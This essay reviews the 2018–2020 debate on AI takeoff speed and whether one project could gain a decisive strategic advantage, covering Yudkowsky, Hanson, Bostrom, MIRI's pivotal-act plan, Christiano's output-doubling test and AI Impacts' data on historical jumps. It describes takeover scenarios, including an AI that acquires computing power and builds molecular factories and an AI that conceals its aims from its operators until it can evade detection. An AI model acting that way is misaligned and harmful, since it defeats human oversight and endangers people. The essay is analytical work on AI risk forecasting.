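# How the 2018–2020 turn toward slow takeoff weakened the case for a decisive AI project

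## The argument for a single decisive project

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Researchers who think AGI could be dangerous have long disagreed about how to prepare for it, but until about 2017 one plan was central to the small field of AI safety. Its proponents believed that the first project to build a sufficiently capable AI would suddenly outclass everyone else in the world. They concluded that a careful project should get there before the careless ones and use its lead to end the danger from their AI. Between 2018 and 2020, several writers attacked the assumptions behind this plan for a "decisive project". Some of them argued that AI would progress continuously, without any one great jump.

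The plan grew out of an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, the most powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has changed little. In a slow takeoff, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano later defined it, weaker AI transforms the world first, and world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

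Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, defended the idea of a sudden takeoff by a single AI in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. The posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being their word for the explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its most systematic treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and MIRI drew practical conclusions in a strategy statement at the end of 2017. None of them wrote the argument down as a numbered proof, but it needs four premises:

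1. The first project past a critical level of capability soon outclasses everyone else.
2. That capability sits in one general agent, a system that pursues goals across many fields.
3. The danger is one unsafe system that takes over, so one actor can end the danger by stopping the others.
4. The critical system must be safe at the first try.

The conclusion is that a careful project should be first and should act decisively once it is.

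### How the first project pulls ahead

The case for the first premise depends on what an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrowed a number from nuclear physics as a metaphor. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first such pile, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Fermi could control the reaction because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

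If *k* is below 1, an AI's self-improvements bring ever smaller returns and its progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the growth of the whole economy and no single system matters much. An intelligence explosion occurs when *k* is far above 1 and the returns arrive quickly, before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky had already put a simple version into an equation. Suppose that computer speed *s* grows exponentially with the time *t* that engineers spend on research, so that *s* = e^t in suitable units. Now let the engineers themselves run as software on the chips they design. Their own experienced time *y* then passes at the speed of the chips:

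dy/dt = e^y, and so y = −ln(C − t).

This function reaches infinity at the finite date *C*. If the first doubling of speed takes eighteen months, the next takes nine calendar months, and each later doubling takes less time still. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic because physics rules out infinite computation and the model contains faster minds but no smarter ones. He used it to distinguish a true feedback loop from a one-time gain. He guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time of chip performance from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. Giving engineers who run as software chips from six doublings ahead would multiply their rate of progress by 64. Hanson replied that the model was extremely stark and left out elements that even the simplest standard growth models contain.

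Rapid growth alone does not put one project far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky argued that the leading national economy does not keep pulling away from the others because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because it could easily import what others had discovered. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not pass into the chimpanzee gene pool. He expected AI to look more like the second case, with a few secretive projects whose systems differ too much to exchange improvements. A seven-day lead could then grow large enough for the leading AI to shut down or restrain any competitor it chose. If the returns were steep enough, the other conditions would hardly matter, since a rival would be unlikely to find the same trick in those few days.

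Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A world is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several hold comparable power. If rivals could keep pace, the careful project might still build a safe AGI first, but that would not protect the world from an unsafe one built by the next project. Safety would then depend on all the leading developers, or on governments strong enough to restrain them.

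### One agent and one chance

Yudkowsky illustrated the explosion with a story in which an AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computing power and works out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which send back custom proteins, and it uses these to build its own molecular factories. The story relies on the second premise, since a single system carries out all of these steps even though they belong to quite different fields. This requires a design that can spread over more and more hardware while its parts still serve one set of goals. Yudkowsky also described the opposite case, in which any large machine intelligence has to split into pieces with local goals because it cannot move information around inside itself fast enough.

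If this premise alone failed, one project could still be far ahead of the rest of the world, but it would have a collection of narrower systems that people had to direct and combine. Its advantage might still be decisive, but a company or government would hold it, so who commands that organisation would be a more pressing question than whether a machine has the right goals.

The third premise supplies the reason to stop other projects. If the danger lies in any one unsafe system gaining control, every new project is another chance of disaster, however good the last one was. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A pivotal act, in the sense that matters here, is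 a single action, taken with powerful AI, that removes the danger of others building unsafe AI. Arbital has a broader definition, which since about 2021 takes in any good event that overturns the existing situation and settles a win or makes one far likelier. One of its examples is an AI of limited scope that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising. Another is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them ten thousand times faster, so that they have time to work out how to make AI safe. A cure for cancer does not qualify, because the research that leads to dangerous systems would go on as before. (Critics later proposed, for instance in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that many institutions should share the task.)

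But a catastrophe might also come from interactions among many AI systems, each doing what its owner asked. In that case, stopping every rogue system would not remove the danger. An actor would have to govern those interactions year after year, a much larger undertaking than a single act.

Yudkowsky thought that people probably get only one chance to build something smarter than themselves that cares about what they care about. He also thought that a near miss would count for little, just as someone who dials nine tenths of a phone number correctly does not reach a person who is nine tenths the right one. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funded work on the problem, compared the task to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, replied that this whole framework might be "completely off".

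Without this last premise, it would still matter who came first, since the winner could dominate the world. But the winner would not need to take such extraordinary care in advance. Developers could find and repair faults in a working system and pass on what they had learned, so a project with ordinary standards might do well enough.

A sudden jump in capability gives the leader a gap that nobody can close and leaves no time to learn from systems almost as strong as the critical one. Evidence against such a jump therefore weakens the first and fourth premises. It weakens the second and third less, since they concern the form AI takes and how it does harm.

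### MIRI's plan of 2017

MIRI (2017) published its version of the conclusion that December, with an appeal for donations. Its staff reasoned backwards from a good outcome, asking at each stage what would most likely have led to it. They argued that humanity should not settle its long-run future in a hurry, so it needs a stable period in which to think. Before that period can begin, someone has to end what they called the acute risk period, the years in which AGI carries a significant chance of an existential catastrophe. They thought this would take a powerful new technology, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have AGI systems automate a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. They concluded that the developers should build a "minimal aligned AGI" that reliably does what they intend and has only the capabilities those tasks require, because each added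 capability makes the system harder to keep safe.

The project that does this needs a technological edge over its rivals. It also needs to be what MIRI called "operationally adequate", which meant, among other things, having strong security, closed research, trustworthy command and a high priority on alignment. Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims match those of its developers. MIRI's staff believed no existing project met all the conditions for adequacy.

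They wanted the lead mainly for the extra time. They expected that most approaches to AGI could not be made safe afterwards without delays of several years, so a project had to be far enough ahead to keep its lead through the delay. Yudkowsky had earlier described the same handicap. A careful project might require its AI to prove each change to its own design correct before making it, while a less restrained competitor skipped the proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms, very different from anything one would build with safety in mind from the start. The plan therefore required the most cautious developers to finish first by a wide margin while using a slower method, which would be difficult even if all four premises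 held.

MIRI described its own work as research that would help AGI developers choose designs they could understand and make safe, and it did not propose to be the decisive project itself. The chain of steps described the most plausible path to a good outcome and was not a forecast that the outcome would be good. In a footnote, MIRI's staff wrote that other paths were less probable but still deserved some of the world's resources.

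### Hanson's objection

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that most critics of the intelligence explosion objected to its speed, and to him "fast" meant weeks or hours. Hanson objected mainly to the claim that it would be local, and doubted that one small team could get there before everyone else. He still expected rapid change. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson thought that people would learn to run copies of human brains as software and that the cheap copies would quickly transform the labour market and the economy. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had predicted a world economy that doubled in between a month and a year.

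Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its own tools to improve those tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He then described a real attempt at something similar. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later made the same point about minds, comparing them to cities, which nobody redesigns from a single theory because their value lies in countless details that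 depend on one another.

Hanson also asked what makes the best competitor in a field much better than the second best. On his list, the gap widens when designs depend on a few crucial choices and when the first comer can seize and defend resources. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added several of his own, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. He thought this speed was part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's inventions gave him a small, one-time gain that did not lead to further improvements.

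Hanson also had a historical reason for doubt. He counted three sudden, lasting rises in overall growth in the last few million years, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Some years later, he wrote in *Foom Debate, Again* that dozens of other new factors had come and gone without such an effect, so an AI's ability to redesign itself was unlikely to have one either. The gains had also spread more equally with each transition, apparently because people had found better ways to share innovations. Yudkowsky answered that farming and science had not changed the human brain, and that a system able to rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking would be unlike anything on Hanson's list.

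Neither side had much evidence. Hanson drew his lesson from three transitions, a small sample, and called it "useful if weak". Yudkowsky relied heavily on a single case, the evolution of human intelligence, which no one engineered. They disagreed about whether self-redesign is one more source of growth or a different kind of change, and in 2008 no AI system improved itself enough to settle the question.

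The two views led to nearly opposite practical advice. Hanson told people who feared a single dominant winner to encourage whatever keeps competitors level, such as shared standards or rival projects that own stakes in one another. Yudkowsky considered giving a "nice" project enough money, computing power and talent to stay ahead. Hanson's objection is strongest against the first premise, and it is the early form of the gradualist view that others developed after 2017. The world Hanson expected was not necessarily safe, however. Yudkowsky noted that if many AIs traded improvements, people could be left behind like the inhabitants of a poor country cut off from foreign capital, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

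### How certain a single winner was

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long takeoff lasts. If it takes hours or days, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time, and the first probably gains the advantage. If it takes decades, others have time to catch up, and perhaps no project gains one. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. He compared these durations with past races for strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons, in which the nearest follower typically trailed the leader by a few months to a few years. He also gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes, where competition among cheaply copied digital workers could push wages down to subsistence. He thought even such a world might later come under a single power.

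Confidence also varied within MIRI. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, one participant said that Yudkowsky's expectations were concentrated on certain developments while his own were more spread out. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared what they found, and Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson in the same year that this had helped shift him "significantly" towards thinking that a world of many interacting AIs was "not completely unthinkable". But he kept the plan, writing that even where many AIs were the default outcome, it might be feasible to give one well-intentioned project a large enough advantage in research to end up alone at the top.

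## Christiano's argument for continuous progress

Ten years after Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, also argued that no single project was likely to leap ahead of the world. He disagreed with many of Hanson's claims about how messy minds and tools are, and thought they distracted from a simpler argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, a blog essay of 24 February, Christiano (2018) expected an intelligence explosion and agreed with Yudkowsky about most of what would happen once a superintelligent AI existed, but disagreed with him about the years before that.

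Christiano argued that a worse version of almost anything is easier to build, so someone will probably have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. He added that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, because it would make the economy grow almost as fast as the better one would and give its owners almost as much military power. If he was right, the better AI will arrive in a world that earlier AI has already changed, and its builders will face rivals who own something nearly as good. Christiano thought most of the history of technology fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

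He also argued from financial incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits for half a year. Similarly, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a fairly large military advantage and used it to seize what the later project owned.

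The word "slow" has misled many readers. Christiano meant that AI would have a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems will already have done a great deal by the time the most powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky later called this description disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later, and so expect the large impacts to be further from today. But Christiano was measuring timing relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and by that measure his description is correct.

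The difference matters for anyone planning a decisive project. In Christiano's view, people who expected a fast takeoff were preparing for a world much like 2018's, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He was preparing for one where "everything is already going crazy". Governments would see AI coming and researchers could test safety methods on real systems, but they would have only a few years, in a rapidly changing world.

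### A test based on world output

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every takeoff with a one-year doubling would pass, because output would also double over the four years containing that year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, while doubling in one year means growing by 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the rate of recent decades, output takes about 23 years to double.

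He predicted the same pattern on a longer scale, with an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before the first two-year doubling (41% a year). He also thought AI that could produce growth of, say, 50% a year would probably come years before AI that could produce 100%. He described a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%.

The idea has some basis in economic history. World output over the last 10,000 years has roughly followed a hyperbola, so each doubling has tended to take less time than the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such trends "continuous, but fast". The Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia, but it can also be seen as a continuation of the same curve. Christiano expected AI to continue that curve, with even faster growth.

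In research for AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past violations of the pattern. He found a borderline case in the late Middle Ages, when output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo did not count it as a true violation, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, which he thought might make this a different kind of case. Estimates of medieval output are rough, so the record only modestly supports the test.

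How much warning a slow takeoff would give depends on how the output of AI combines with that of people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raised the worry that AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on total output until it was about to transform the economy. In the discussion that followed, Christiano worked through the simplest case. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that the two outputs simply add up, and suppose AI output triples every year. Set human output at a constant 1 and call AI output *a*. Over one year the total goes from 1 + *a* to 1 + 3*a*, and this is a doubling when

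1 + 3*a* = 2(1 + *a*), and so *a* = 1.

The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI produces as much as people do. Working backwards from that moment gives these figures:

| Years from the moment when AI output equals human output | AI output | Total output | Growth in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2% |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 7% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 20% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 50% |
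| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

In the four years before the one-year doubling, total output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of the doubling that slow takeoff requires. If human output also rises by 3% a year, the factor is about 2.2 and takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the factor is only 1.5 and takeoff counts as fast. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is close to AI output tripling every year. Even at that boundary, the economy grows by only about 10% in the first two of the four years, so someone watching only output statistics would have about two years' notice.

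Christiano said in the same discussion that he had given fast takeoff, by this test, a 30% probability when he wrote his essay and would now give it 40–50%. He placed almost all of that probability close to the boundary with slow takeoff. He gave less than 10% to really abrupt scenarios, in which AI jumps from minor to overwhelming importance, and that estimate had kept falling. One reason he still leaned towards slow takeoff was that people and AI may produce more together than they would separately, which would let AI raise output before it could replace anyone. Another participant thought this effect would be negligible.

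### Whether a slightly worse AI has slightly less impact

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage, then debated it with Christiano in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before the critical one, if only by hours, but he called it "massively invalid" to infer that its impact would be only slightly smaller. He argued that an earlier system could have 95% of the later one's technology and less than 10% of its impact. As examples, he said that no company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, and that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, he added, but these were not machines that flew a little more slowly.

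He also described thresholds in an AI's surroundings. An AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what its actions mean would do nothing, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that is sure it can hide everything would act. Its behaviour would therefore change suddenly even though the ability to deceive had grown smoothly, perhaps over a few hours.

Christiano replied that his claim was about what successive systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much technology they would share. He argued that if one AI can go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could do it in a month, and the earlier one would have become overwhelming first. He attributed most apparent jumps to a lack of earlier investment. He thought DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised people because a large laboratory had entered a field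 in which individual programmers had built the best systems, and that even this jump was equivalent to only a few years of ordinary progress. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research in 2021, and he expected spending to reach trillions eventually. With so many people searching, he argued, nobody at the frontier would find an easy and enormous improvement.

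Yudkowsky doubted that they would all be searching in the right place. The Wright Flyer accounted for little of the spending on travelling machines, and the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. The critical AI might likewise be a strange prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry, and someone could put a billion dollars into it before anyone else had put in a hundred million. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for things that people could know but few do, and he thought Christiano's picture allowed for none on the path to AGI. He granted that AGI might instead come from the approaches attracting most of the investment, though he thought everyone would die in that case too.

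Yudkowsky's business examples are weaker than they look. Amazon's early rivals are not worth a tenth as much today because customers went to Amazon, which is little evidence of how well the rivals' websites worked. The Wright Flyer and the atomic pile are better examples, and they make the dispute partly about investment. Christiano conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within one year. The example of the deceptive AI does not depend on investment. Developers in a crowded, well-funded field could watch a system improve steadily and still learn nothing about how it would behave once it could avoid detection.

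### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimpanzees have no science and almost no technology. If natural selection had favoured technological ability all along, the comparison would suggest that three times as much computing power and a little adjustment can turn a nearly useless AI into one that dominates the planet.

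Christiano answered that natural selection favoured traits that helped individuals survive and reproduce, and that the ability of human groups to build and discover things was almost a side effect. A process can improve smoothly on the trait it selects for and still jump on another. AI developers select for usefulness and will build the most useful system they can at every stage, so the AI at the stage comparable to a chimpanzee will be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Christiano thought it would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018, but that by the time it does appear, other people will have systems that are nearly as good.

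Christiano gave a similar answer to the idea of a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can learn almost anything. If generality is so valuable, he argued, developers will sacrifice speed and low cost to get it as early as possible, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true" but thought it proved little. He objected that someone could give the weak general system a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano's argument did not imply that the result would take years to become dangerous.

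Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had explained away the jump from chimpanzees to humans without showing that AI would avoid one. Selection had shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet those brains could also design nuclear power plants. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, a small change to something like a chimpanzee must be able to open up many fields at once. He took this to be a fact about which minds are possible, true whatever selection favoured. He called it an "argument from ignorance" to conclude from the differences between evolution and engineering that AI will progress smoothly.

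Yudkowsky conceded that current methods might advance more smoothly than evolution did. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting them in many small steps to reduce their errors. He thought this had given GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, broad but shallow ability, with less depth than a chimpanzee's. But he thought someone might still come across the deeper kind.

Christiano's answer weakens the analogy considerably. If selection for usefulness makes usefulness grow smoothly, the history of apes is no guide to AI. But he needed separate evidence for that premise, and he had to take it from other technologies. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his answer, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The author also remarked that Christiano's continuous takeoff was much faster than anything in the mainstream.

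### AI that improves AI

Christiano treated self-improvement like any other ability, and expected AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. He told Yudkowsky that at some point people and AI together will make progress in AI twice as fast as people could alone. Speed might double again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24. Yudkowsky's 2008 equation had the same form, with a first doubling of eighteen months and a second of nine.

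Both men described an intelligence explosion but differed over how fast AI would be progressing when it overtook human researchers. Christiano expected this to happen when AI was progressing about as fast as they were. AI might then take roughly a year to become twice as useful, and he saw no reason to expect it to take only weeks or seconds. He argued that human culture overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast, and did not have to become infinitely fast first.

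Yudkowsky returned to his nuclear metaphor. Raising a nuclear pile's multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, from 0.999 to 1.001 takes little change in design but completely changes the output. At 0.999, a single neutron starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons in total, and the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. He also pointed out that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI. That is a very short time in evolutionary terms, and the equivalent for AI might be a month or an hour.

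The metaphor shows that a small improvement can start an explosion, but not that the explosion will be quick. At *k* = 1.001 the number of neutrons takes about 693 generations to double, though in a pile a generation can last a tiny fraction of a second. But if each round of AI improvement needs weeks of experiments or new hardware, an AI just past the threshold will improve slowly at first, and its rivals may pass the threshold too. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on quick rounds or a much larger *k*, as he had made clear in his 2013 account.

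Christiano's conclusion that progress will be smooth holds only if people keep using AI to improve AI as it becomes able to. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers held up the research. Christiano replied that if people refused to use AI for this purpose, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing, a hard takeoff was "very likely". A long ban on automated AI research could therefore cause a jump in progress when it ended.

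### Danger without growth

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no stage of 30% or even 3,000% growth before then. He argued that the main obstacle to growth was the need for permission. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came from the years of approvals afterward. An AI that translated perfectly would not abolish restrictions on migration and trade, and an AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. But an AI able to make its own molecular machines would not need permission. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

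Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on, with little success. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such a year would count in Christiano's favour if AI was clearly the cause, but his own theory predicted hardly anything unusual before the catastrophe. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that someone with such a theory should not claim credit when events seemed to support it.

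Kokotajlo had already argued against output as a measure in 2020, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He wrote that the date that matters for planning is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Nobody has shown that the AI abilities that will bring about that point are the same ones that will speed up growth, or that both effects will follow after the same delay. An AI that hides its aims may need only to neutralise its opponents, which could take much less time than spreading a new technology through the world economy. In that case, the public might see years of striking AI systems and the point of no return would still pass before growth picked up.

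Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans, and it was fairly clear which part of the world would shape the others. Yet output appeared to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth before 1700 was already high by historical standards, at 0.14% a year. Kokotajlo replied that this figure seemed to be for population, while his own were for output. He had chosen 1700 because growth first began to look unusual then, and he thought the point of no return had passed earlier.

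Kokotajlo thought danger could come before growth, at the same time, or years later, and he wrote that a single historical analogy should not carry much weight. He wanted to define takeoff by what planners care about, such as how many actors hold comparable power, how aware people are of the risk, and whether smaller accidents give warning. By his account, Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expected companies to develop and release AI products so much faster than older products that each generation could speed up the economy before a much better one arrived.

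Large changes in technology may also barely show up in output statistics. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a standard basket ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. A fixed income then buys about 1.8 times as many baskets as before. If AI makes the same goods ten thousand times cheaper instead, the income buys about twice as many as before. The technology is a thousand times better in the second case, but measured output is only about 10% higher.

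### Trend, speed and calendar time

Much of the argument about "slow" and "fast" takeoff confuses discontinuity, the rate of progress and calendar time. A discontinuity is a break in trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years of progress at the past rate would have brought the same improvement. The rate of progress is the steepness of the trend, so a technology that steadily improves tenfold every year progresses very fast without any discontinuity. Calendar time is the time between two milestones, such as human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

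Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In AI Impacts' summary of his terms, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, and a moderate one takes months or years. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate in Bostrom's sense. The economy in the table above shows how much the three properties can differ. AI output triples every year with no break in trend, yet AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

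A break in trend could put one project ahead of all its rivals at once. If progress is steep but unbroken, rivals can stay within a few months of the leader, though even that lead may be a large advantage. The date when advanced AI arrives limits how long governments have to pass laws and researchers have to learn from weaker systems. Christiano argued mainly against a break in trend, and whether he was right does not determine how many years remain.

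### World growth in 2026

In 2021 Christiano put world growth at 3–4% a year, and in 2026 the world economy is still growing by a few per cent a year. There has been no year of 10% growth, the early sign that Christiano suggested to Yudkowsky. Output is nowhere near twice its 2022 level, as a four-year doubling ending in 2026 would require, and it has not doubled in a single year either, so the test has no result yet.

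However, a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition now needs time. Suppose the first one-year doubling of output begins in January 2029. For output to have doubled over the previous four years, 2025 to 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of 2027 and 2028 if it grew by about 3% in each of the first two years. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy that soon, after little economic change, is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if AI abilities improve smoothly throughout.

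Christiano tied his forecast to longer timelines. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2021 whether his forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055, he answered that some of his important assumptions would then have been false. In the discussion of the tripling example, he gave the 2030s as his most likely date for transformative AI and suggested that a slow takeoff is hard to picture mainly for people who expect it in the 2020s.

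Even a fast takeoff by this test would not show that one project can outclass the rest. The test measures how far AI has spread through the economy, not who owns the best system, so world output could stay on trend until the last year while several companies had systems of almost equal ability.

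## Evidence on sudden jumps, in other technologies and in AI

Christiano expected AI to improve without great jumps partly because most technologies had improved that way. AI Impacts had been collecting cases of sudden progress since 2015. In February 2018, the month of Christiano's essay, the group published a page on whether to expect a jump around the arrival of AGI. It called the base rate of large jumps across all technologies "extremely low". Its researchers had seen no argument that convinced them AGI would be an exception, but they considered the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

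The researchers also drew a consequence for planning. A jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and more likely that a single deployment of AI would matter far more than the rest. They wrote that arguably neither could happen without a large jump, so the importance of planning for either depends on how likely a jump is. If they were right, a low chance of a jump greatly weakens the case for a decisive project. (A lead of a few months might still be enough where progress is steep.)

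They considered eleven reasons to think AGI might be special, including the comparison with chimpanzees and the idea of an intelligence explosion. Another was that intelligence might depend on one simple idea, which somebody could find in a single step. They answered that people have discovered many simple things, yet jumps are rare. A further argument was that someone who has built one AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies. They replied that this is true of all software, and that a new audio player spreads to millions of machines without causing a jump because each machine already had a slightly worse one. They also considered the argument that the first complete replacement for a human could be superhuman in most respects, since a car safe enough to drive itself might already be far better than people at noticing bicycles. They answered that people can usually combine a tool with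 their own skills long before it can replace them, though they granted that nobody can lend a computer's speed to a human driver.

Most of these answers rely on the same reasoning. If the feature in question caused jumps, other technologies with it would have jumped too, and they rarely did. The answers are therefore only as reliable as the count of past jumps. At the time, the researchers had verified about five and had not finished looking.

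### Effort follows payoffs

One of the eleven reasons was that steady technical progress can cross a threshold at which its value suddenly rises. For example, boats get a little better every year until they can reach the next island. AI Impacts replied that theory gives more reason to expect smooth progress in things people value directly than in technical measures.

Its example was a gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second than at just under, while extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Suppose current guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second. Whoever makes the fast gun can charge a hundred times as much for it, so manufacturers will keep spending more to reach 500 until the gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed may then jump, but value for money hardly changes, because the buyer pays much more for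 the much better gun, and the maker earns little more than before. The researchers presented this as a theoretical argument and did not know how well history supported it.

Christiano's point about investors is similar, and both arguments require people to anticipate the payoff. Manufacturers have to know about the threshold at 500 metres per second, and more spending has to help them reach it sooner. If nobody knows about the threshold, nobody spends money on reaching it, and whoever crosses it first gets the whole gain cheaply.

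Smooth progress in value for money would not stop a rich actor that wants power from buying a large lead. A government at war may pay almost anything for a weapon that gives it an ability no other country has, even if the weapon is poor value.

### The full study

The full study is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in April 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress and chose measures that each invention might have affected. They then collected historical data for 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights and deaths from syphilis.

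They measured a jump by how many years early it came:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate of progress − years since the last value.

For instance, suppose a measure has risen by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new value to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it.

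Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for the group. Ten events had caused large and robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
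| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
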